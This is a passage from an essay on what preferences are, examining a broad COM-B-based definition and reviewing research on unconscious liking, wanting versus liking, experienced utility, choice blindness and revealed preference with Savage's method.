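| What counts as a preference | Kind of motivation | In the runner's case |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Automatic | She craves fresh air |
| Emotional reaction | Automatic | Her spirits lift when she reaches the river |
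| Habit | Automatic | She has her shoes on before she has thought about it |
| Intention | Reflective | She resolved on Sunday to run three times this week |
| Identity | Reflective | She thinks of herself as a runner |
| Belief about consequences | Reflective | She believes that running will protect her heart |

This list is mixed, and even the items that look most like desires may not belong in one category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers dispute whether preferring mangoes to peaches, craving gin and aiming at world conquest are fundamentally the same state of mind.

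More seriously, several of the items could be present without any liking. A woman who hates running might still go out from habit, because she had resolved to, or to protect her heart. COM-B allows for this, because motivation in that model only has to energise and direct behaviour. The step from motivation to liking is the weakest part of the derivation, and the health research does not support it.

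*Capability, opportunity, and motivation*, an empirical test of COM-B, describes the model as requiring that the motivation for a behaviour be stronger than the motivation for any competing behaviour. Franklin and colleagues mention this comparison when they summarise the model, but leave it out of the definition they derive from it.

The evidence for the two tools was gathered for other purposes. When two of the researchers who built COM-B's wider framework independently used it to classify the parts of an English tobacco strategy, they agreed 88 per cent of the time. That is good evidence that people can classify health programmes consistently, but it doesn't help decide whether a habit is a preference. The domains have weaker support. Cane and colleagues asked nineteen experts to sort 112 concepts into whatever groups they liked, and scored how distinct the resulting groups were. The average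 score was 0.29, on a scale where 1 meant clearly separate groups and the researchers took anything below 0.25 as little evidence of reliable structure.

### The diagram of preference change

Franklin and colleagues put their definition to work in a causal diagram with four parts: preference, behaviour, capability and choice architecture. Choice architecture is the environment in which people act, including physical things such as time and location and social things such as other people's expectations. The arrows run as follows:

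- Preference and behaviour influence each other.
- Behaviour and capability influence each other.
- Behaviour and choice architecture influence each other.
- Choice architecture influences preference.
- Capability influences preference.
- Choice architecture influences capability.

Suppose a boy's parents leave a guitar in the living room. This changes his choice architecture, and he picks the guitar up. He gets better with practice, and because people tend to prefer activities they find easy, he begins to like playing. He then plays more and eventually talks his parents into buying an amplifier, which changes the living room again. The guitar might also have appealed to him on sight, and a chord book left beside it would have helped him learn.

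The link from behaviour to preference is the least familiar of these links, and it has independent support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. This happens mostly when the person's initial preference was weak or uncertain, so a boy who already hated the guitar would be less likely to come to like it by playing it.

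The diagram has four parts and nine of the twelve possible arrows between them. It leaves out only the direct effects of preference on capability, of preference on choice architecture, and of capability on choice architecture, so it rules out very little. It also doesn't show how strong any effect is. The authors call it preliminary. But it explains why they wanted a definition that separates preference from behaviour, since they could hardly study how one causes the other if the two were the same thing.

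### Changes that choices do not show

The best argument for the broad definition is that a system can change what people like without changing what they choose, at least for a while. For example, a woman might read the politics page of a news app for ten minutes every morning. The app begins to show angry comments about one party beneath the articles, and she comes to dislike the party's supporters, including some on her own street. She still reads the same articles for the same ten minutes, so the app's record of her choices doesn't change, and she can't vote differently until the next election, which is two years away.

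Thoma could reply that the reader's hypothetical choices have changed, because she would now avoid sitting next to a neighbour she used to like. That seems right, so the example counts only against defining preference by actual choices, though those are the choices the app records.

Other changes would not show up in hypothetical choices either. Suppose a viewer rates her enjoyment of thrillers at 9, comedies at 7 and an evening walk at 5. After a year of heavy use of a video app, she rates them at 6, 4 and 2. She enjoys all three less, but their order and the gaps between them are the same, so she might make exactly the same choices as before, even between lotteries. An economist who defines preference by choice would have to say that her preferences had not changed. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but the people who run the app ought to know about her loss of enjoyment, and the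 broad definition covers it.

This matters for an ethical argument that Franklin and colleagues make. People who design choices to steer behaviour, for instance by making one pension plan the default, often defend themselves by saying that everyone remains free to choose differently. Franklin and colleagues reply that if behaviour changes preferences, these designers are influencing preferences too. How often recommender systems do the same is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

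### Where beliefs belong

Franklin and colleagues intend their definition to include more conative states, which aim to bring something about, while cognitive states aim to describe how things are. *Conative Phenomenology* traces this division to Plato's *Republic* and explains that philosophers of mind commonly treat desire as the basic conative state and belief as the basic cognitive one.

Under that division, the runner's belief that running will protect her heart is cognitive. It is true or false, and she could hold it while hating exercise. Atkins, Francis and colleagues (2017), in *A guide to using the Theoretical Domains Framework of behaviour change*, define a belief about consequences as accepting that something is true about a behaviour's outcomes. Franklin and colleagues cite this guide but count such beliefs as conative states because the beliefs fall under reflective motivation.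 Ashton and Franklin later remarked that other researchers also use "preference" for beliefs about the world, but the definition they had adopted already includes some of those beliefs.

*Applying the Behavioural Change Wheel to Encourage Higher Welfare Food Choices* describes the evaluations in reflective motivation as beliefs about what is desirable or undesirable. On this more charitable reading, the runner's belief that her morning run is worth the effort might count as conative, but her belief about her heart still would not.

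Knowledge makes the position stranger, because COM-B places it under capability. If a doctor tells the runner that exercise protects the heart, her capability increases because she knows something new, and her preference changes because she has a new belief about consequences. Health researchers have a reason to separate knowledge from such beliefs, since a smoker can know that smoking causes cancer and not believe that it will happen to him. But the boundary is faint even for experts. The nineteen experts who sorted concepts freely for Cane and colleagues produced no separate group for knowledge, although eighteen others who were given the label assigned concepts to it with some confidence.

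### Causes of liking, and likings without a ranking

A similar overlap affects memory, which the diagram also places under capability. Tony refused one of his pizzas because he remembered being ill. If the memory made him dislike the idea of pepperoni, his remembering was a preference under the definition, though it would be more natural to say that the memory caused his dislike.

A liking can also outlast its cause. A woman may come to like jazz because it reminds her of her father, and still like it and buy concert tickets years after it stops reminding her of him. If her preference was the process of being reminded, she no longer has that preference, even though she still likes jazz.

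Tracking why people like things can be useful. A reader might like a newspaper at first for its accuracy and later for its insults, while liking it just as much throughout. A record of how much she liked it would not show this change, which she might be unhappy to learn about. But a researcher can record why she likes the newspaper without calling the reason a preference.

The definition also doesn't specify how likings combine into a ranking. Someone who likes both tea and coffee may prefer either one, or neither. *Preference as Desire* defends the view that preference is just stronger desire, which would fill this gap. Franklin and colleagues mention a similar idea, but they also cite evidence that people judge an object differently when they compare it with others than when they consider it alone. A man might rate one flat at 8 and another at 7 a week later, then take the second when he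 sees them together, so we couldn't work out his ranking from the two ratings.

It is also unclear whether liking a single thing is more basic than preferring one thing to another. Schulz (2015), whom the paper cites for the idea of a conative state, asks in *Preferences vs. Desires* whether such states are fundamentally about one object or comparative. He finds that neither the structure of rational choice theory nor computational efficiency can settle the question, and tentatively favors the comparative view.

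### A narrower wording

The broad definition is useful because it includes automatic influences and isn't limited to choices people have actually made, but a narrower definition could have both advantages. We could say that a person prefers A to B when she is more favourably disposed towards A, even if she is unaware of it or has never had to choose between them. "Liking" would then mean her response to one thing. Beliefs, memories and habits could cause a liking or a preference without being either.

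*An Ontological Model of User Preferences* defines preference in roughly this way. The definition makes no assumption about how a person evaluates the options, so a gut reaction can produce a preference just as deliberation can. Because it ties preference to choice, it would not count a viewer's enjoying everything less as a change in preference, but we can still describe her accurately by saying that she likes things less and her preferences are the same.

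Two of the four authors, Franklin and Ashton, have since moved towards such a separation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which they co-wrote, holds that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On that view a reason is an input to a preference, whereas under the 2022 wording a reason that made someone like a thing could itself count as a preference. The narrower wording makes more work for anyone studying an app's influence, because they would have to measure liking, ranking and belief separately. They would probably have to do that anyway to find out what the app had changed.

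### What the student liked

Under the broad definition, the student had several preferences at midnight. Whatever made the clips enjoyable was one. Her stress was another if it made her like distractions, and so was her belief that the clips would help her pass, if it made them more appealing. She may also have had a preference for sleep, because she could like the thought of bed and the clips at the same time, but we can't tell from this which she preferred.

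The definition works best for the fall in her enjoyment from 8 to 3. She kept watching for the whole hour, so she would look satisfied in the app's records, but by this definition we can say that one of her preferences weakened.

The broad definition works worst in the exam example. If an on-screen message had told the student that the clips were useless for revision, Franklin and colleagues could say that her preference had changed, because she had lost a belief about consequences, or that her capability had improved, because she knew more. Making the clips funnier would also have counted as changing her preference. Under the narrower wording, the message would have corrected a false belief, and the jokes would have made her like the clips more.

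## Whether liking can be unconscious and can separate from wanting

Under Franklin and colleagues' broad definition, an unconscious process can count as a preference if it brings about "a sense of liking". For example, a man who warms to a stranger because she resembles an old friend may know that he likes her without knowing why. The idea that he could like her without knowing it is much stranger. The definition also leaves open whether liking something makes a person try to get it, and there is good evidence that one can occur without the other.

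### Liking without recognition

Most psychologists in the 1970s assumed that people have to identify a thing, at least roughly, before they can like or dislike it. In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that feelings come from a system partly independent of thinking, so we may like or fear something before we know what it is.

Part of his evidence was the mere exposure effect, people's tendency to like a thing more after encountering it repeatedly. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, tested whether this happens when people can't recognise what they have seen. They showed each of 24 people ten irregular black octagons, five times each, for a thousandth of a second at a time. Then they showed each old octagon beside a new one for a full second, and asked which the person liked better and which had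 appeared before. People picked out the old octagon as familiar 48 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, but they liked it better 60 per cent of the time. Sixteen of the 24 liked the old octagon better in more than half the pairs, while only five recognised it in more than half. If everyone had guessed, about nine people would have scored above half on each test.

These people were more confident about which shapes they liked than about which they had seen, and when they said they were only guessing which shape they liked, they chose the one they had seen before no more often than chance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people can like something without recognising it, but not that they can like it without knowing that they do. It is also weak evidence that liking comes before recognition, because people took 2.76 seconds to say which shape they liked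 and 2.97 seconds to say which they had seen, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Later attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. In three experiments, Fox and Burns found no mere exposure effect for things people did not recognise. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (De Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) describes one team that found a stronger effect after exposures of 5 milliseconds than after exposures of 500, and another that found an effect only when people had seen the pictures often enough, and for long enough, to recognise them well.

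De Zilva's team suspected that some people in the earlier experiments had glimpsed the pictures and later forgotten them. So they showed a picture to one eye for a second and flashing coloured patterns to the other, which usually hides the picture for the whole time. After every showing, they asked whether the person had seen the picture. They began with 1,005 students for an experiment with abstract outlines and 240 for one with faces. They left out any picture that a student had seen when it should have been hidden, or missed when it should have been visible. The table gives the size of the mere exposure effect as *d*, a standard measure on which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

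| | Students saw the pictures | Students did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 0.17 (842 students) | 0.02 (597 students) |
| Faces | 0.86 (188 students) | 0.06 (78 students) |

The gap between seen and unseen pictures was statistically reliable only for faces. In the outline experiment, 36 per cent of the students noticed at least one picture that the patterns should have hidden, as did 64 per cent in the face experiment. The usual memory test afterwards would not have identified any of them. This suggests that some of the earlier evidence came from people who had seen more than the experimenters realised. However, de Zilva and colleagues accept that flashing patterns may block more of the brain's processing than a very brief exposure does. Zajonc still held in a later review, *Mere Exposure*, that the effect occurs without awareness, but the case for this now looks weaker than it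 did in 1980.

### Hidden faces and a fruit drink

To show that a liking is itself unconscious, an experimenter has to change what people do while they sincerely report no change in how they feel. Berridge and Winkielman (2003) argued in *What is an unconscious emotion* that this can happen. The best-known evidence comes from *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005).

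In one experiment, 39 students rated their thirst and then judged whether a series of neutral faces were male or female. A hidden face appeared for 16 milliseconds just before each one. The students could not identify the hidden faces, and scored 51.6 per cent when they had to choose between two possibilities. The first eight hidden faces were neutral, to give a baseline. The next eight were all happy, all angry or all neutral, depending on the student. The students then rated their mood and arousal and helped themselves to a lemon-lime drink, while the experimenters secretly weighed what they poured and drank. Some students rated first and others drank first. The results for thirsty students were as follows.

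| Hidden faces | Poured | Drank | Mood (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. Their moods were slightly worse after the happy faces, but not significantly. Students of average or low thirst showed no reliable difference in drinking.

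In another experiment, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and then valued it. Those who valued it immediately would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Those who first completed a twenty-adjective mood questionnaire offered about the same after either. Thirsty students also wanted more of the drink after happy faces, and mood again did not reliably change.

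These effects are very large for such a slight cause, and the samples were small. The figures in the table are statistical estimates for someone well above average in thirst, and with 39 students split into three groups, few in each group can have been that thirsty. When the experimenters gave the same students a second round with the opposite expressions, they found no effect in either experiment. They suggested that the students had got used to the faces or that their first reactions were hard to reverse. Either is possible, but we would also expect this result if the original effect had been partly luck.

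Later experiments give the effect some support. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, which Winkielman co-wrote, again found that pleasant faces and pictures increased consumption more than unpleasant ones did. Whether people could see the faces made no significant difference. Pleasant and unpleasant words tended to have the opposite effect, which a simple theory of good and bad feelings would not predict. An exact replication by an independent team, using several hundred thirsty participants, would be more convincing.

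The result is also hard to call unconscious *liking*, because the hidden faces did not change how delicious the students found the drink in either experiment. They changed how much the students drank, how much more they wanted and what they would pay, which looks more like a change in wanting. Zhang and Winkielman (2026), in *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, suggest instead that the happy faces made the students consciously perceive the drink as better, without noticing any change in themselves. This would explain why their moods stayed the same. Zhang and Winkielman support this by saying that the students rated the drink more favourably, but this is true of what they would pay and how much more they wanted, not of how delicious they found it.

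### A feeling too faint or brief to report

A sceptic can also say that the students consciously felt pleasure or displeasure, but too weakly or briefly for the questionnaires to detect. Winkielman and colleagues concede that failing to find a change in mood never proves there was none. They reply that reactions strong enough to alter drinking so much should have been noticeable. That doesn't follow, since a very slight feeling can decide between options that are otherwise equal. A shopper who finds one of two jams slightly nicer may buy it every week.

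The timing of the questions also supports the sceptic. The effect on price had disappeared by the time students finished the twenty-item questionnaire, and such a brief feeling could have faded while they filled it in. The students whose prices did differ rated their moods only after valuing the drink. The drinking experiment is less open to this objection, because it asked only two questions about feelings and some students answered them immediately after seeing the faces.

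The questionnaires may also have measured the wrong feeling. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* reports that hidden pleasant and unpleasant words changed the potency of people's moods (roughly, how strong or weak they felt) but not how good or bad they felt. A question about pleasantness alone would have missed this. But the twenty adjectives included "strong", and students gave it almost the same score after happy and angry faces.

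Other experiments count against the sceptic. People can usually set a feeling aside once they know it has an irrelevant cause. But when Winkielman, Zajonc and Schwarz (1997), in *Subliminal affective priming resists attributional interventions*, gave people another explanation for any feelings they noticed, hidden faces still influenced their ratings of Chinese characters. Zhang and Winkielman also cite an experiment in which people tried to detect briefly flashed faces by paying attention to their own feelings. They did no better than before, though even a faint conscious feeling should have helped. Another study electrically stimulated the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. Eight people had bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, but only one of them reported fear.

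This evidence makes it likely that parts of an emotional reaction can happen without any feeling. But a racing heart isn't the same as liking something, and nobody has yet shown that an adult can like a particular drink or person without being able to tell.

### What implicit attitude tests measure

Psychologists also look for unnoticed likings using implicit attitude tests, which measure attitudes without asking people about them. In the best-known one, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a person sorts words as fast as she can using two keys. In one round she presses the left key for flowers and pleasant words and the right key for insects and unpleasant words. In another round the flowers and insects swap keys. If she takes 700 milliseconds per word when flowers share a key with pleasant words and 850 when insects do, the researcher infers that she associates flowers with pleasant things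 more readily than insects.

An implicit test can show that someone likes flowers without showing that she is unaware of liking them. The word "implicit" can refer to an attitude she doesn't know she has or to one that was measured indirectly, and the test establishes only the second. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019), which combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants, avoids this confusion by defining implicit measures as response biases on implicit tasks. This definition leaves open whether people are aware of their attitudes.

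Researchers can test whether people are aware of their implicit attitudes by asking them to predict their scores on implicit measures. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 replications of a study in which people predicted their results on Implicit Association Tests about five pairs of social groups. In all 17, participants accurately predicted the pattern of their results. *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) reports that people can also predict their results on other implicit measures. The effect may be smaller outside the original setting, since Morris and Kurdi, in *Awareness of implicit attitudes*, found a considerably smaller effect in a fairly diverse online sample.

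People can predict their implicit attitudes accurately without looking inward, just as a man might predict that he has high cholesterol because he knows what he eats. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* raises this objection to the earlier studies, which all used groups that participants already knew a lot about. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2024), in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, therefore gave people new attitudes in the laboratory, pushing their implicit attitudes one way and their stated attitudes the other. People's predictions were either unrelated to their implicit scores or accurate only when their two attitudes happened to agree. The researchers conclude that implicit attitudes are largely unconscious.

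Gawronski and Corneille (2024), in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects*, are more doubtful. They ask separately whether people are unaware of an attitude, of its causes and of its effects on their behavior, and find surprisingly little strong evidence for any of the three. The laboratory result is probably the best evidence against them, but an IAT score is a difference between reaction times, and someone could know how she feels about a new group without knowing how that feeling will affect her reaction times. A quick association formed in a laboratory also might not amount to a liking at all.

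### Wanting without liking

The evidence that liking and wanting are separate is much stronger, and most of it comes from animals. Kent Berridge, one of the researchers behind the fruit drink experiments, developed this distinction with his University of Michigan colleague Terry Robinson. By "wanting" they mean a motivational pull towards a reward, rather than a considered desire such as wanting to learn Greek. A sight or smell can set off this pull.

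Researchers needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal works for food, so they used its facial reactions to taste. A rat with sugar water in its mouth sticks out its tongue and licks its lips, while one that tastes something bitter gapes and shakes its head. Human babies and apes react in similar ways. The researchers squirt the liquid straight into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to want it or go and get it, and then count the reactions on slow-motion film.

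The table summarises several experiments by Berridge and his colleagues. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that many scientists once thought produced pleasure. The nucleus accumbens is a small region deep in the brain that responds to dopamine.

| What the experimenters did | Wanting (seeking or eating food) | Liking (facial reactions to sweetness) |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' reward circuits | Disappeared; rats starved unless someone fed them | Normal |
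| Altered mice genetically so that they had extra dopamine | Increased | No increase |
| Electrically stimulated rats' lateral hypothalamus | Increased | No increase, and sometimes more signs of disgust |
| Injected an opioid into one small spot in rats' nucleus accumbens | Increased | Increased |
| Injected the same opioid around that spot | Increased | No increase |

Removing dopamine eliminated wanting but left liking intact, while adding dopamine increased only wanting. Opioids in one spot in the brain increased both. Damage to another brain area, the ventral pallidum, can make rats react to sugar as if it were bitter.

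A later experiment by Berridge and Mike Robinson rules out the idea that rats want only what they remember liking. They taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow. The rats disliked the water and kept away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the taste of the salty water.

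In a rat with an intact brain, the facial reactions depend on more than the taste. A hungry rat reacts more favourably to sugar, and a rat that was once sick after tasting something sweet will gape at it. Critics can object that the reactions are reflexes, since a rat shows some of them even after an experimenter has disconnected the higher parts of its brain, but the effects of hunger and past sickness make them a reasonable measure of liking as an affective response. They don't show whether the rat consciously enjoys anything.

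Terry Robinson and Berridge used the distinction to explain addiction. On their theory, repeated drug use sensitises the dopamine system, so that things associated with the drug, such as a pipe or a street corner, trigger increasingly strong wanting, while the drug gives no more pleasure than before and often less. Studies of people partly support this. Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005) temporarily lowered cocaine users' dopamine through their diet. The users craved cocaine less but enjoyed it as much, as the theory predicts. They also took as much of it, which is harder to explain if craving drives use.

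Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) found something closer to wanting without awareness. They let men with a history of opioid addiction work for injections by pressing a lever thousands of times. The men gave up when the injections contained only salt water but kept pressing for a low dose of morphine, even though they reported no effect from it. The study was very small, and a dose too low to notice may still have relieved some discomfort. A 2010 survey of about 3,000 patients with Parkinson's disease found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 per cent of those taking drugs that imitate dopamine, compared with 7 per cent of the others. The survey did not measure enjoyment, so it supports the link between dopamine and wanting but does not show that wanting separated from liking.

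Wanting without much liking would explain why the student kept watching clips at midnight after her enjoyment had fallen. Her belief that she was revising would also explain it, and we can't use her viewing record to tell these explanations apart.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar distinction without using brain science. An outcome's decision utility is the weight it has in a person's choices. Economists construct this utility from choices, as with the traveller and her lottery ticket. Experienced utility is the quality of the experience itself, which we would measure by asking someone how good or bad she feels at each moment and adding up the answers.

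In 1993, Kahneman and three colleagues published an experiment that tested whether liking and wanting can separate. Thirty-two students held one hand in uncomfortably cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. On another occasion they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Later the students had to choose one of the two trials to repeat, and 22 chose the longer one.

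To see why this is odd, suppose a student feels pain of 8 out of 10 throughout the first minute, and an average of 7 during the extra half-minute as it falls from 8 to 6. These figures are invented. Adding up the pain second by second gives

short trial: 60 × 8 = 480

long trial: 60 × 8 + 30 × 7 = 690.

The longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one and more. Kahneman's explanation was that people choose by memory, and that their memory of an episode depends mainly on its worst moment and its end, and little on how long it lasted. If we average the worst moment and the last, the short trial scores 8 and the long one scores (8 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7, so the long one seems less bad.

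The experiment doesn't show that the students made a mistake. They may have cared about how an experience ends, as people do with holidays and novels, and thought an easier finish worth another half-minute of discomfort. Either way, they did not choose the option with the least total pain, so a researcher could not have worked out from their choices how much each trial hurt.

Choice and enjoyment seem to diverge for different reasons in the cold-water and salty-lever experiments. The students seem to have relied on a misleading memory, and a more accurate record of their pain might have changed their minds. The rats went to the lever even though all their memories of it were bad. People who want a drug they no longer enjoy may be more like the rats. If so, reminding them how little they enjoy it may not be enough to stop them wanting it.

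### Defending a choice one did not make

If people's choices don't show what they like, we can ask them instead, but a 2005 study by the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and two colleagues found a weakness in this method. An experimenter held up 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, and 120 people pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

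People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those for their real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the substituted face had, such as earrings, so those features cannot have been the reason for their choice.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick in 2010 with 180 shoppers who compared jams and teas at a supermarket. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, no more than half of the shoppers noticed.

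These studies show that people can explain a choice sincerely and fluently without describing what caused it. They seem to work out plausible reasons from what is in front of them, and to do much the same when nobody has tricked them. The studies also show that people can forget or overlook which option they chose, at least briefly and when little is at stake.

People in choice blindness experiments may still have had preferences to begin with. A person may have liked one face slightly more and then lost track of which it was, especially if the faces were similar. She may also have noticed something odd and been too polite to accuse the experimenter. And somebody who is wrong about why she chose a jam may still be right that the jam in her mouth tastes good. The drink experiments relied on such reports of current feelings, so choice blindness is weaker evidence against those experiments than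 it might seem.

In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues let people choose between the same faces again. Those who had been given the face they rejected, without noticing the switch, became more likely to choose it. This fits the evidence that choosing something makes people value it more, except that here they only believed they had chosen it.

### Consequences for the three definitions

An economist who identifies preference with choice can accept all these results. She would say that the thirsty students who saw happy faces had a stronger preference for the drink, that the drug user prefers the drug, and that most of the students with cold hands preferred the longer trial. But she can't infer that people are better off when they get what they prefer. This was already clear from Sen's example of the honest official, who gives up money for a principle. The drug user is a harder case because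 no principle is involved, and he may get nothing that he enjoys or approves of.

The same drug user is a problem for Hausman, who holds that a person's total comparative evaluation and her beliefs together determine her choices. Suppose a man takes a drug that he thinks is worse for him in every way. Hausman can say that the man preferred the drug at that moment, but then a "total evaluation" includes urges that the man rejects. Or he can say that the man acted against his preference, and give up the claim that preferences and beliefs determine choice. Unconscious liking is less of a problem for him, because he allows a gut reaction to count as an evaluation. Choice blindness weakens one advantage of his view, that we can learn about people's preferences by asking them. We can still ask people how they rank things now, but we have less reason to trust their explanations of earlier choices.

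The broad definition has the opposite problem. It requires a sense of liking, so it seems to exclude reactions that nobody feels. It also excludes wanting something without liking it, although Franklin and colleagues include desires in their list. An app that made people crave it while they enjoyed it less would then create no new preference, yet this is surely one of the cases they were worried about. The narrower wording, on which a person prefers A to B when she is more favourably disposed towards A, is no clearer. She might be more strongly drawn to A but enjoy B more, so anyone using that wording has to specify whether they mean wanting or liking.

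### Separating unconscious from unreported liking

A better version of the fruit drink experiment could help show whether the students' liking was unconscious or only unreported. It would have to measure liking separately from wanting, and question people before a brief feeling could fade. Stockart and Schreiber (2024) present ten recommendations from researchers with a range of theories about consciousness on how to design, analyse and report such studies.

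Each person could sip a drink after being shown hidden neutral faces, then sip the same drink again after hidden happy or angry ones. They would immediately say whether the second sip was better or worse, with no option to call the sips equal, and how sure they were. Sensors would record small movements of their facial muscles as they tasted it, as a sign of liking that doesn't depend on what they report. Another group would be shown only neutral faces, but their second sip would be slightly sweeter or less sweet. The experimenters would adjust the sugar until it changed facial reactions as much as the hidden faces did.

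If the hidden faces cause a faint conscious liking, people should say "better" more often after happy faces than after angry ones, especially when they feel fairly sure. They should also say it about as often as people who got the sweeter drink. If the liking is unconscious, their facial reactions should change as much as those of the sweeter-drink group, but their answers should not change. If they want more of the drink but neither their facial reactions nor their answers change, the hidden faces probably affected only wanting.

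A sceptic could still insist that people have a conscious feeling that none of these answers reveals, and no experiment of this kind could rule that out. A more practical difficulty is that the experiment would need many people. Finding no change in the answers means little unless the experiment could have detected a small one, and the failed second round in 2005 suggests that each person may provide only one useful answer. With 2,500 people seeing happy faces and 2,500 seeing angry ones, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 1.4 percentage points. An experiment of that size could reliably detect a difference of four or five points, but it would need more than seventy times as many people as the two 2005 experiments combined.

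## Whether beliefs and moods can be kept apart from preferences

In Shakespeare's play, Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, believes she is dead and drinks poison, but she is only drugged. He chose death when he could still have had a life with her, but it would be absurd to say that he preferred death to a life with Juliet. Hausman uses the case to argue that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who already knows what the chooser believes. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concluded that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it.

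Guala makes the same point with two friends. Tony goes to the restaurant Bella Napoli because he believes that Vesuvio, which he prefers, is closed. Vincent believes both are open and goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. Neither man gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would be sorry to lose the fair but believes that nobody else will pay, while Vincent hates Christmas fairs. An organiser might persuade Tony to give by showing him that his neighbours had already given, but this would not persuade Vincent.

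Inferring beliefs from choices has the same problem. If we knew that Tony preferred Vesuvio, we could work out from his dinner at Bella Napoli that he thought Vesuvio was closed. But we can't work out either his preferences or his beliefs from his behaviour alone, because we need to know one to infer the other.

### Thoma's reply

Thoma accepts that economists need to know something about an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. Romeo believes he can only die or live without Juliet, so his choice reveals that he prefers dying to living without her. It reveals nothing about how he ranks life with Juliet, because he does not think that is possible. Thoma calls this a "limited mentalism". The economist describes the options as the agent sees them, but makes no claim about what moves him to choose and still treats preference as a pattern of choice.

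The reply deals with Romeo, and also with the shopper who bought brown eggs, since the shopper chose what he thought was the more nutritious kind. But Hausman points out that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, since Vincent chose Bella Napoli over Vesuvio and Tony chose it when he thought he couldn't go to Vesuvio. Nobody could see this difference by watching them walk through the door, so it is no longer quite true that anyone can check a choice, which was one attraction of the choice reading.

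Guala thinks that economists who bring in beliefs betray the original aim of the theory, unless they can define beliefs by behaviour too. This is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to keep psychology out altogether, but it is less damaging to Thoma, who mainly wants economists to avoid theories about the causes of choice. An economist can often find out what people believe without such a theory, for example by asking Tony whether he thought Vesuvio was open.

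Uncertainty is a bigger problem for her. Suppose Romeo had been only nine-tenths sure that Juliet was dead. He would have been choosing between death and a gamble, with one chance in ten of a life with Juliet and nine in ten of a life without her. To describe this gamble, an economist has to put a number on Romeo's confidence. If that number has to come from his choices, we also need to know how much he valued each outcome, so the reasoning is circular again.

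### Savage's method

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1954 to get out of the circle by working out beliefs and values together. According to Siniscalchi (2021), a key part of Savage's theory is the idea that belief can and should be tied to observable behaviour.

Savage starts with states, which are the ways the world might turn out, such as rain or no rain. An act gives the agent some outcome in each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for instance, gives her a soaking if it rains and free hands if it doesn't. Savage proved that if her preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, she ranks them as if by the formula

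value of an act = sum over all states of P(state) × u(outcome in that state),

where P is her probability for each state and u is her utility for each outcome. There is only one P that fits, and only one u apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The method relies on offering the same prize for different events. If a woman would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on rain when either bet could win her £10, she presumably thinks heads is more likely. To get a number, we can replace the coin with a bag of 100 balls and change how many are red until she doesn't mind whether her prize depends on rain or on drawing a red ball. If that happens at 40 red balls, her probability of rain is 0.4. Once we know her probabilities, we can use them to measure her utilities, as with the traveller and her lottery ticket. Economists can also use side bets to learn what a person believes while she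 is making another decision, provided that the decision and the bets both count towards what she receives.

This assumes that £10 is worth as much to her when it rains as when it's dry. Savage's axioms require her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, so she must prefer more money to less whatever the weather. They also require that which event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. But she can meet both requirements even if an extra pound matters less to her when it rains, perhaps because she stays indoors and has nothing to spend it on. Savage gets a single P only by using the same u in every state.

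### A bet on rain

Suppose she is just willing to pay £40 for a bet that returns £100 if it rains. She will be £60 better off in the rain and £40 worse off in the dry. Let p be her probability of rain, and assume that her utility is linear, so that in any given weather each pound matters as much as the last. If money matters equally in both weathers, then

60p = 40(1 − p), so p = 0.4.

If money matters half as much to her in the rain, then

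½ × 60p = 40(1 − p), so p = 4/7, or about 0.57.

She pays £40 on both calculations, though she thinks it will probably stay dry on the first and probably rain on the second.

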